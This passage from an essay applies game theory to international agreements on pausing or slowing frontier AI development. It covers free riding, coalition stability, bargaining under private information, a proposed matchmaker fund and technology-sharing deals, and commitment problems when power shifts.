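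Undeclared chips are the weakest point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies should be able to find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect finding undeclared chips to be the first task to become unmanageable, as better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. If new chips were already under control, the search for old ones would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began. This is a reason to make an agreement while dangerous projects still need a great many chips.

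## Many developers and free riding

Most of the models so far have two players. With more players, a developer has another reason to stay out of a pause. If enough others hold back, it can keep racing and still benefit from the safety their restraint provides. Economists call this free riding, and it can keep the number of developers in an agreement small even if every member complies and inspectors would catch any violation.

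### Olson on large groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that the members of a large group will supply too little of a good they all share, unless the group compels them to contribute or offers a private reward that only contributors receive.

In one version of the argument this is a theorem. Suppose that each developer's restraint produces a safety benefit worth 10, shared equally among all n developers, and that a developer gives up 3.5 by restraining. A developer then gains from its own restraint only if 10/n is more than 3.5. Restraint is dominant with two developers, where each one's share is 5, but racing is dominant with three, where the share is 3.33, and in every larger group. In a group of ten, the share is 1, so a fine on racing or a reward for restraint would have to exceed 2.5 to change a developer's choice.

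The proof requires each developer's share to shrink as the group grows, but protection from a catastrophe doesn't obviously shrink that way. Survival is worth as much to a developer with ninety-nine rivals as to a developer with one. The difference that one developer can make probably does shrink, since stopping one racer out of a hundred may barely change the danger. Large groups also spend more on bargaining and monitoring. For AI, Olson's claim is a plausible tendency with exceptions. For example, a developer that valued its own restraint at 4 would restrain alone in a group of any size, and the rest would free ride.

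### Why four developers out of ten would restrain

No authority can compel states to contribute, so economists studying pollution treaties in the early 1990s asked how many countries would sign one voluntarily. They borrowed their test of a coalition's stability from models of price cartels, as Chander and Tulkens (2006) recount in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*. A coalition is stable under this test if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability).

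In an example with ten identical developers, each one that restrains loses 3.5 and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. Each developer gets 0 if all race and 6.5 (10 − 3.5) if all restrain. If k of them form a coalition that maximizes its members' total payoff while the others race, each member's restraint adds k to that total and subtracts 3.5, so the coalition restrains only if it has at least four members.

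| Coalition size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

If a member left a coalition of four, the remaining three would stop restraining, so no member leaves. If a member left a coalition of five, the other four would continue, so it would save 3.5 and lose only the 1 that its own restraint gave it. The gain from leaving is also 2.5 at every larger size, so no coalition above four is internally stable. A coalition of three is not externally stable, because a fourth developer could raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5 by joining. The only stable coalition that restrains therefore has four members, and it gives the ten developers a total of 26 out of a possible 65.

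The test does not determine which four of the ten developers sign. They could form 210 different coalitions of that size, and each developer prefers one that it isn't in. This makes it a game of chicken, in which all ten may wait for others to sign.

The stable coalition is always the smallest one for which restraint pays, so more developers participate when there is less to gain from cooperation. If restraint cost 8.5, nine developers would restrain, but a complete agreement would give each developer only 1.5. If it cost 1.5, only two would restrain, although a complete agreement would give each developer 8.5. Adding developers does not enlarge the coalition, which would still have four members with a hundred developers and the original figures.

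Published models reach similar conclusions. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties without an outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco found that stable coalitions exist but contain only a few countries. According to Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, the incentive to free ride is stronger with "leakage", where outsiders respond to restraint by doing more of what the members have given up. If racing outsiders cancelled 40% of the benefit from each member's restraint, it would take six developers to make restraint worthwhile, and each would gain only 0.1.

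The analysis so far assumes that each developer adds separately to the danger. In the models of pacing, the most advanced developer alone determined it. Suppose, then, that each of the ten gets a benefit of 10 if all restrain and nothing if even one races. A developer that breaks away now drops from 6.5 to 0, so free riding is impossible and restraint by all ten is an equilibrium without any treaty. The obstacle becomes trust, because each developer has to be at least 35% confident that all nine others will restrain. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs about 89% confidence in each one. A private prize worth more than 6.5 for racing alone would bring back the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma.

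### What the others do when one leaves

A fifth member leaves because it expects the other four to carry on. A minimum-participation clause changes that expectation by making the agreement void unless a stated number of developers take part. If the clause requires all ten, a developer that stays out gets 0 instead of 9, so it does better by joining and getting 6.5.

Such a clause is weak if nine developers have signed and the tenth refuses, because the nine would get 5.5 each by going ahead anyway and nothing by honouring the clause. A developer that expects them to drop the clause will refuse to sign, because it would then get 9. A requirement of ten also gives every developer a veto, including any that would never sign. With a requirement of eight, the agreement could take effect despite two refusals. The eight members would get 4.5 each and the two outsiders 8 each.

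Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, made a similar change and reached a far more hopeful result about pollution. They assumed that if any country or group leaves an agreement, the remaining countries each act alone. Under that assumption, they constructed an agreement among all countries that no country or group would gain by leaving. Game theorists call the set of such agreements the core.

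The same reasoning applies to the ten developers. A developer that left alone would get 0, because the other nine would all race. Even a group of nine that left together and kept exercising restraint would get 5.5 each, less than the 6.5 each gets by staying. Full restraint is therefore in the core.

*Cooperation vs. free riding in international environmental affairs* (Tulkens 1997) traces the disagreement between the two theorems to different notions of a stable group, so neither theorem refutes the other. One notion assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating after a member leaves, and the other assumes that they disband. The first assumption seems more natural, since the nine remaining developers would each lose 5.5 by disbanding. But *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) defends the hopeful prediction by assuming that coalitions are farsighted, meaning that they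 judge a move by its final outcome. Nine developers might disband because they expect this to bring the tenth back.

That defence works only if the developers are patient and have time to punish the one that left. It fails if that developer can win permanently first. The others must also be willing to carry out the punishment when they are tempted to forgive. In one of Barrett's models, countries interact repeatedly but can use only punishments that they would not later agree to abandon, and his pessimistic conclusion holds again.

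Whether the full coalition forms can also depend on assumptions about communication. Chander and Tulkens describe a model by Eric Maskin in which any player may cut off communication with some of the others, and the full coalition does not form. Maskin told them that it would form without this assumption.

### Penalties, payments and modest targets

Outsiders in the example benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves. A club changes this by penalizing those who stay out. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge tariffs on imports from every non-member. For each of the ten developers, any penalty above 2.5 makes joining a coalition that restrains better than staying out, whatever the coalition's size.

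A small club may not be able to impose a penalty that large. Suppose that each member can refuse to deal with an outsider, which reduces the outsider's payoff by 0.5. Four members can then impose a penalty of 2, which is too small to make anyone else join, but six can impose 3, which is enough to bring in everyone. Clubs of four and ten are therefore both stable, and developers could stay stuck at four.

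Members must also be willing to impose the penalty, even though it costs them trade too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The equivalent for AI would be a separate agreement for each danger, perhaps starting with a ban on using AI for biological weapons, which Amodei ranked as most feasible.

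Members can also pay others to join, which drops the assumption that each developer bears its own costs. If all ten restrain, a recruit gives up 2.5 compared with free riding on the other nine. Four founding members could pay the other six slightly more than 2.5 each, about 15 in all, and still get about 2.75 each instead of 0.5. But each founder would then be tempted to leave, since it would get 9 if the rest carried on. In the version of their paper published in 1993, Carraro and Siniscalco showed that payments financed by the coalition can bring in more countries, even all of them, if some countries commit to staying. The payments here also require everyone to know what restraint costs each developer.

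Actual treaties have sometimes done better than the theory predicts. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, tries to explain this by dropping the assumption that members maximise their joint welfare, which commits them to ambitious targets and so gives free riders a lot to gain. Suppose a developer that adopts a milder form of restraint loses 0.6 and gives every developer, including itself, 0.5. Its net loss is 0.1, so a penalty just above that makes restraint dominant. All ten developers then get 4.4 each, more than even the free riders get when four developers restrain fully. If developers lose as little from moderate pacing as Amodei believes, an agreement on it could survive with penalties far too weak to sustain a pause.

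### "The Tragedy of Productivity"

One recent paper claims to identify exactly when coordination fails. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, places AI governance in a class of "structural tragedies". The class also includes climate change and the failure of working hours to keep falling as productivity rises. It has five conditions:

- several players decide independently;
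- each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, which harms the others;
- seeking an advantage is dominant for every player;
- everyone prefers universal restraint to universal advantage-seeking;
- structural barriers, such as the lack of an authority or of reliable verification, prevent enforcement.

Applied to AI, the main theorem assumes a game that meets the conditions about independent players and harmful choices. It states that the other three conditions hold if and only if universal racing is the only equilibrium, is stable, is worse for everyone than restraint, and will persist without radical change.

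The conditions already contain much of this conclusion. If racing is every developer's dominant strategy, it follows immediately that universal racing is the only equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem also assumes that everyone would prefer mutual restraint, and the claim that racing persists adds little to the assumption that nobody can enforce an agreement. The conditions are sufficient for the conclusion, but the theorem is not evidence that AI developers meet them.

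The claim that they are also necessary is wrong. In the KU Leuven model, mutual racing is the only equilibrium even when racing is dominant for the laggard alone and both states would prefer a mutual pause. The proof about enforcement has a similar gap. Dasdan argues that without the barriers, the folk theorem would make restraint an equilibrium. But racing forever would also be an equilibrium, so the tragedy could persist.

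Dasdan counts bank runs among the cases that meet every condition. But a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw, so withdrawing is not a dominant strategy. A bank run is closer to a stag hunt with many players, where reassurance can be enough to prevent withdrawals. Because the checklist classes bank runs as cases of dominance, it can't be used to tell whether AI developers need an enforcer or only confidence in one another.

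The paper gives a verbal argument that racing is the dominant strategy for AI developers. A developer that accelerates may capture the market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back may become obsolete if they accelerate. Dasdan argues that everyone would still prefer mutual restraint because the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, which makes the expected value of winning negative. But a developer that believed this would stop if its rivals did, so racing would no longer be dominant. Dasdan concedes that developers might discount the danger, in which case wasted spending would still make the race inefficient. That version avoids the contradiction, but the collective loss from racing is much smaller.

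The evidence for the AI case is thin. Dasdan points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Countries at war are a poor guide to what rivals at peace could agree to. Dasdan does say that a verified voluntary pause of at least twelve months that included the major developers would refute the framework. The absence of such a pause so far is weak support for the framework, since it is equally consistent with a stag hunt.

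The paper also ranks problems by difficulty with a "Tragedy Index", which is based on Dasdan's own judgement. Dasdan rates each condition as low, medium, high or extreme, converts the ratings to 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and takes their geometric mean. Highly advanced AI gets two highs and three extremes, for an index of 3,981, while climate change and nuclear rivalry each get 1,000. Dasdan describes the difference as orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about four. The ratings differ by three steps in total, and each step multiplies the index by about 1.6. Dasdan acknowledges that the choice of powers of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and with powers of two the factor would be about 1.5. The paper gives today's AI competition an index of about 1,000, but its ratings and formula yield 1,585.

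### How many developers matter

Dasdan counts universities and open-source communities among the players as well as companies and states. The important number for an agreement is how many developers could undo the others' restraint, and that number is small at the frontier. Epoch AI published a table in May 2026 in which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had models that scored at least 155 on its index of AI capabilities. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. If the costs and benefits in the example applied to five developers instead of ten, the stable coalition of four would include all but one.

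The concentrated supply of advanced chips also helps. A club that controlled the supply could impose a heavy penalty even with only a few members, and so avoid stalling at four members. A country that export controls had already cut off would have less to lose from the penalty, so the club would have to offer it access to chips as a reward.

Better algorithms gradually weaken this control. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. It took about an eleventh as much compute to train and scored almost as well, with 148 to GPT-5's 150.

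Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). More recent figures for particular skills are higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven on a test of visual reasoning. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the general gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest.

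The lag limits what the leading companies can achieve by themselves. If they paused for a year while followers four months behind kept up their usual speed, the followers would catch up after four months and spend the other eight moving ahead. If the leaders slowed to half speed instead, the followers would catch up in eight months. Followers that learn from the leaders' work would probably take longer, as in Gan's scenario, where catching up took twice as long as the original lag. At that ratio, closing a gap of four to seven months would take eight to fourteen months. If the leaders want an agreement to last longer than that, the followers must join it or lose their supply of chips.

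Open-weight models also make private rewards less valuable. A club could share its members' best systems only with those who restrain, but outsiders could download a substitute a few months later. A developer that releases a model's weights and later joins an agreement can stop training new models, but it can't recall the copies others have made. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous capabilities. It regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

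Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open-source models, according to the same article.

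## Private information and payments for slowing down

Developers that gain from restraint could pay those that lose from it, as four founding members did when they paid six others to join their agreement. Those payments worked because everyone knew what restraint cost each developer. Economists have proved that when costs are private, deals that would benefit both sides can fail, however the parties negotiate.

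### The Coase theorem

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase challenged the view that only a ban or a tax stops one party from harming another. Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* retells the example of a rancher whose cattle destroy a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher isn't liable for the damage and bargaining costs nothing, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer cattle.

Suppose that the leading AI developer would lose c = 0.3 by pausing and its rival would gain b = 0.6. A payment of 0.45 from the rival would then leave each of them 0.15 better off. If the rival instead had a legal right to demand the pause, the leader would offer at most 0.3 to avoid pausing, and the rival would refuse anything below 0.6. The leader pauses in both cases, and the law affects only whether the rival pays for it.

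The Coase theorem generalises this. What the theorem claims has long been disputed, but *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) develops a logically valid version, in which rational parties with no transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. In this example, the efficient outcome is for the leader to pause whenever b is greater than c. Both sides knew b and c, and the result changes when they don't.

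### Bargaining without knowing the other side's value

Suppose c and b are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Only the leader knows c, and only the rival knows b. A pause is worthwhile half the time. If the leader paused exactly when it was worthwhile, the average gain would be 1/6, counting the cases without a pause as 0.

The rival could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of p. The leader accepts if c is below p, so the rival expects to gain p(b − p), which is greatest when p is b/2. A rival with b at 0.6 therefore offers 0.3. A leader with c at 0.4 refuses, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5. The rival doesn't offer more because it would also pay more when the leader would have accepted less. This procedure produces a pause only a quarter of the time, and the average gain is 1/8.

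Better procedures exist, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none secures every worthwhile deal. They considered a buyer and a seller, and a leader that sells its own pause fits the same description. The theorem assumes that:

- each side knows its own value and sees the other's as random and independent of its own;
- the range of possible costs overlaps the range of possible benefits, and every value in each range can occur;
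- either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose;
- no outsider adds money;
- each side maximises its expected gain, and so tells the truth only if lying doesn't pay.

The theorem covers any negotiation, including one with months of offers and counteroffers. A mediator could ask each side for its value in confidence and then play the strategy that a side with that value would use in equilibrium. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator would then play a strategy no better for it than its own equilibrium strategy. This is the revelation principle, and it means the proof only has to consider mediators to whom both sides tell the truth.

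Suppose such a mediator orders a pause whenever b is greater than c. A leader with cost c then pauses with probability 1 − c. If it claimed a cost higher by a small amount ε, it would still pause in nearly all the same cases, but on the terms meant for a leader with that higher cost. To keep it honest, the mediator must give it an expected gain about ε(1 − c) larger than that of the higher-cost leader. A leader with cost 1 must expect to gain at least 0, so adding up these steps from c to 1 shows that a leader with cost c must expect to gain at least (1 − c)²/2. The average of this minimum over all possible costs is 1/6.

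By the same reasoning, the rival must expect at least b²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two sides together therefore need 1/3 on average, but worthwhile pauses create only 1/6, so the mediator is short by 1/6.

Without outside money, the mediator does best by ordering a pause only when b exceeds c by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or 84% of the possible 1/6. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure that achieves this. Each side secretly names a price, and if the rival's offer is higher than the leader's demand, the rival pays the leader the average of the two to pause. In equilibrium, the leader demands 2c/3 + 1/4 and the rival offers 2b/3 + 1/12. With c at 0.4 and b at 0.6, the demand is 0.52 and the offer is 0.48, so there is no deal. With c at 0.3 and b still at 0.6, the demand is 0.45 and the leader pauses for about 0.47.

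The problem is worse for everyone else than the 16% loss suggests. Under the best procedure, a pause happens 28% of the time instead of 50%, so the developers miss 44% of the pauses that would benefit them both. The missed pauses are the ones that would benefit the developers least, but the public might value them just as much as the others. Restraint is still possible, because the theorem rules out only a guarantee that developers will pause whenever they would both gain.

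### Four ways around the theorem

A fixed price works if every plausible benefit exceeds every plausible cost. If c is never above 0.4 and b is never below 0.5, both sides will accept a price of 0.45 without learning anything about each other. But even a modest overlap between the two ranges can prevent worthwhile pauses. If c ranges from 0 to 0.6 and b from 0.4 to 1, a pause is worthwhile 94% of the time, but a price of 0.5 secures it only 69% of the time. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that such losses are at most half of the possible gains when the median cost is below the median benefit.

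An outsider can also supply the missing 1/6. The subsidy raises the chance of a pause from 28% to 50%, so each additional pause costs about 0.76. A government that valued a pause at more than that would have reason to pay, although the money would go to AI developers.

Compulsory participation removes the need for a subsidy. Suppose the leader pauses whenever b is greater than c, and the rival pays the leader

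1/4 + (b² − c²)/2

whether or not there is a pause. If the leader exaggerates its cost, its payment falls by as much as the exaggeration costs the rival on average, so it does best to be honest. The same is true of the rival. The two reach the efficient outcome, but a leader with a cost above 0.59, or a rival with a benefit below 0.41, expects to lose and would withdraw if it could.

Before they learn their own values, each expects to gain 1/12, so both would sign. Developers might therefore find it easier to agree on terms for a future pause while they are unsure how much they would lose by pausing, if something can hold them to the agreement later.

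The last way around Myerson and Satterthwaite's result is to drop their assumption that a pause is worth the same amount of money to a developer however rich it is. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is then possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information.

### When everyone has to agree

Private information is a greater obstacle to a joint pause because many developers must consent. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability of an efficient "yes" approaches zero as the number of parties grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

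Suppose a joint pause costs each developer 0.25. Half of developers, on average, are worried about AI and would gain 1 from the pause, while the rest would gain nothing. Only the developer itself knows whether it is worried. The pause is worthwhile if more than a quarter of developers are worried, but they have to compensate the others.

A worried developer can avoid paying by pretending not to be worried, and it then loses the pause only if its answer tips the decision. The most it will pay on average is therefore the probability that its answer tips the decision. With a hundred developers, that probability is at most 8%. About fifty of them are worried, so together they can raise at most 4 on average. A pause costs 25, so it can happen at most 16% of the time.

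| Developers | Chance that a pause is worthwhile | Upper limit on the chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.6% |

Trade in ordinary goods, by contrast, approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and a later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many proofs of this. A buyer who understates what a good is worth to them may go without it, but a developer still benefits from any pause that others fund, even if it understates how worried it is.

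The limit in this example would do little harm with only five developers at the frontier. The theorem also assumes that the parties' values are independent, but developers' views of the danger come partly from the same evidence, so one developer's answer gives some information about what the others really think. A government that could impose a pause would not need unanimous consent.

### Sharing the proceeds of safety work

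Developers can hide their effort as well as their costs. Suppose the members of an agreement each work on safety but can observe only the total benefit, not how hard anyone worked. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that such a group cannot give every member full incentives if it shares out exactly what it produces.

A member will choose the right amount of effort only if it receives the full value of anything extra it contributes. If one more unit of effort adds 1 to the group's output, that member's share has to rise by 1. Since nobody knows who made the effort, everyone's share has to rise by 1, but the group has only 1 more to distribute. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof that also covers payment rules with sudden jumps. When output falls, the group has to cut everyone's pay enough to deter any member from shirking, and these cuts add up to more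 than the lost output.

For example, suppose a member who exerts effort a adds a to the group's total benefit and bears a cost of a²/2. Total surplus is highest when each member chooses an effort of 1. If two members share the benefit equally, each chooses 0.5 and the group gets 75% of the maximum surplus. With ten members, each chooses 0.1 and the group gets 19%.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who can keep some of the money. The outsider could pay each of the two members 0.9 if the total reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. Full effort costs a member 0.5, so it is worthwhile if the other member also makes full effort. But a member who expects the other to do nothing will do nothing too, so full effort is possible but not guaranteed. The outsider also profits when the members fall short, so they have to trust the outsider not to make them fail.

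Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that this solution does not generally work for members who dislike risk. For these members, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a bad result, can sometimes produce the best effort without an outsider keeping anything.

### A matchmaker funded by a tax on cooperation

An outsider needs money and authority, and no world government exists to provide them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary intermediary that would finance itself. This matchmaker would pair AI companies that could gain from sharing computing power, data or discoveries, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. The name refers to Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others.

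Each deal in the scheme makes two companies faster rather than paying anyone to slow down, and the research has to make up for the added danger. The scheme builds on Tan's model, in which companies may rationally deploy AI at a negative expected value. Kapelko proves that the fund would eventually end the conditions that make such deployment rational if deals kept coming, the fee stayed fixed and little of the research made AI more capable.

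Kapelko claims using the matchmaker dominates the alternatives. A company can cooperate through the matchmaker, cooperate directly at a cost of s, or not cooperate. If two companies' AI programmes are worth Vᵢ and Vⱼ and cooperation multiplies their combined value by k, they gain (k − 1)(Vᵢ + Vⱼ) in total. The matchmaker is the best option if its fee is below both this gain and s. The comparison leaves out the option of slowing down, so it does not show that restraint is dominant. It also assumes that both companies know the gain and split it equally. Each would actually know more than the other about the value of its own data and discoveries, which is the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed.

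Setting the fee is harder still. It should equal the expected harm from the deal, which Kapelko puts at

λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

Here λ is the rate at which research makes AI safer, τ is the time spent on it before deployment, D is the loss from a misaligned system, and μ is the growth rate of a company's AI programme. Kapelko's working assumption is that, for large companies, the gain "substantially exceeds any reasonable fee". The formula can be used to check this. Since k − 1 appears in both the gain and the fee, it cancels out, and two companies worth V each will pay only if

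D < μV/(λe^(−λτ)).

With λ at 0.1 a year, τ at five years and μ at 0.2 a year, D must be less than 3.3V. If a catastrophe would be worse than that, the correct fee exceeds the gain, so the companies refuse to cooperate. Their refusal avoids the harm but leaves the fund empty. A lower fee would attract them, but the scheme would then reduce risk only if the research prevented more harm than the deals caused.

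The required level of safety is also very high. Suppose D is 100 times the cost of building the system. If the company that comes second gets a quarter of the system's value, the fund works only if deployment is at least 99.5% safe. If second place gets 5%, the figure is 99.94%. In a winner-takes-all race, deployment must be completely safe.

Kapelko accepts that some alignment research also speeds up AI, and proves that above a critical proportion of such research, no number of deals can make the scheme work. In a stricter version of the model, any amount of it means that too many deals do more harm than good. Governments could also ignore a voluntary matchmaker. Kapelko replies that the United States and China barely cooperate on AI anyway, so they would not be avoiding fees on deals with each other. But that also means the matchmaker could collect no fees from their rivalry.

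### Paying with technology

Compensation can take the form of knowledge instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a leader that shares some of its AI knowledge with a laggard, which stops its own research in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

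In the model, research produces discoveries at random. Each discovery has immediate uses, and any of them might turn out to be transformative AI, which rewards the state that gets it first and harms the other. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. The leader continues without slowing down and shares one older discovery for every new one it makes, so its lead stays the same. If either state breaks the terms, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and accidents are rarer because only one state is doing research.

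Whether both states accept the agreement depends on the size of the lead. When ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would never give up, the lead may have to be neither too small nor too large. In one example, the agreement works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

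Higher stakes can help by giving the leader a reason to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in this example, the laggard became willing to accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

Both states in this model know how far apart they are and what each has to gain. A range as narrow as one discovery leaves little room for error in judging the lead, which is difficult when companies keep their best systems secret. Stafford and Trager relax the assumption that each state can see what the other is doing. For some parameter values, the agreement survives even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's secret research, mainly when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do great harm. For others, it also survives if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries and instead receives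 technology on a fixed schedule. In both versions, the states still know how much each values winning, so the problem of private costs and benefits remains.

The main historical evidence is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. When states without them objected, the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that security guarantees also contributed, and that some studies find countries more likely to seek weapons after receiving civilian help. The same risk applies to AI, since knowledge that is useful today may also help a laggard resume the race.

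Payments would avoid that risk but can be harder to sustain. A laggard that accepts cash and stops research falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to racing. Either approach can work where the other fails. Letting the laggard use the leader's systems without learning how they work would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would still become less able to compete.

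## Enforcement when the balance of power is shifting

A laggard that refuses cash because it expects the leader to stop paying later faces a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal and neither is hiding anything, but the side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so the other side may refuse. Political scientists developed the theory to explain wars, and it applies to any bargain that nobody can enforce.

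### Why a declining power refuses a good bargain

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is private information, which also blocks payments between developers. The other is that states may have reason to break a settlement later, and no authority can stop them.

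His model of preventive war has a rising state and a declining one, and each knows exactly how strong the other is and will be. In each period, the rising state proposes terms, and the declining state either accepts them or fights. A war permanently settles the dispute.

To adapt the model to a pause, suppose that country A leads in AI, country B is catching up, and the benefits of AI are worth a total of 1 a year to the two countries. With δ at 0.9, the benefits of all years are worth 10 today. Each year, B proposes how to share that year's benefits, and A either accepts and continues the pause or starts a race. A race has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves nothing for either country. Otherwise, the winner gets all the benefits from then on.

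If A has a 70% chance of winning a race that starts now, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to A and 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 to B. A permanent split of 60% to A and 40% to B would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, so both prefer it to a race.

Now suppose that A's chance of winning a race will fall to q next year and stay there. From then on, A can get only 8q by racing, so B will offer it exactly that and no more. The most B can give A this year is the whole of this year's benefits, which is 1. If A waits, it therefore gets at most 1 + 0.9 × 8q, or 1 + 7.2q. It races now if 5.6 is more than this, which means that

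q < 4.6/7.2,

or about 64%. If p is A's present chance of winning and d is the share of the value that a race destroys, the general condition is

q < [p − (1 − δ)/(1 − d)]/δ.

If q is 50%, B would promise A 60% forever. But next year A would settle for 40% rather than race, so B would have no reason to offer more. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.6 to A, so A races today. B ends up with 2.4 instead of the 4 it would have had if it could have committed to its promise.

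A, the declining state, also has a commitment problem. Fearon points out that if A could commit itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to fight now. But next year A will do no better by fighting than by accepting those terms, so its threat to fight isn't credible.

### When no negotiation can help

The 64% threshold assumes that B makes the offers and so gets everything the two save by avoiding a race. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining state makes the offers instead. If A, the declining state here, makes them, it has to leave B only what B could get by racing, and it keeps the rest. Waiting is then worth up to 2.8 + 7.2q to A, and the threshold drops to about 39%.

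*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives a theorem that covers every other way of negotiating. It considers two parties that divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each use force to secure a share. The bargaining surplus is what they would save by avoiding force. If the amount that one party can secure by force is about to grow by more than this surplus, every equilibrium wastes something. In the example, the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, and the condition holds when q is below 39%.

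The outcome therefore depends on A's later chance of winning as follows:

- below 39%, A races however the two negotiate;
- between 39% and 64%, a pause can survive if A has enough bargaining power;
- above 64%, a pause can survive even if B dictates the terms.

This seems to contradict the folk theorem, in which patient players can sustain restraint. Powell explains that a repeated game is the same in every round, so no player's alternative to cooperating improves and the condition never holds. When power is shifting, patience makes restraint harder to sustain. If B makes the offers, the threshold is 15% when δ is 0.5 and 69% when δ is 0.99. This is because B can compensate A only out of the current year's benefits, which matter less the more both players care about the future.

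### Whether AI moves fast enough

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell is more doubtful. In earlier work, he suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he admitted that such simple models are hard to fit to real cases. His later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, adds that a declining state can also spend more on arms, which makes the shift smaller.

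Whether B can keep A from racing depends on how fast the balance of power shifts. If A's chance of winning drops from 70% to 50% in one year, B cannot stop A from racing. If the same drop is spread in equal steps over four years, B can do so by giving A 92% of the benefits in the first year, then 88%, 84% and 80%, and 40% every year after that. If the drop takes three years, the first step is already too large for B to offset.

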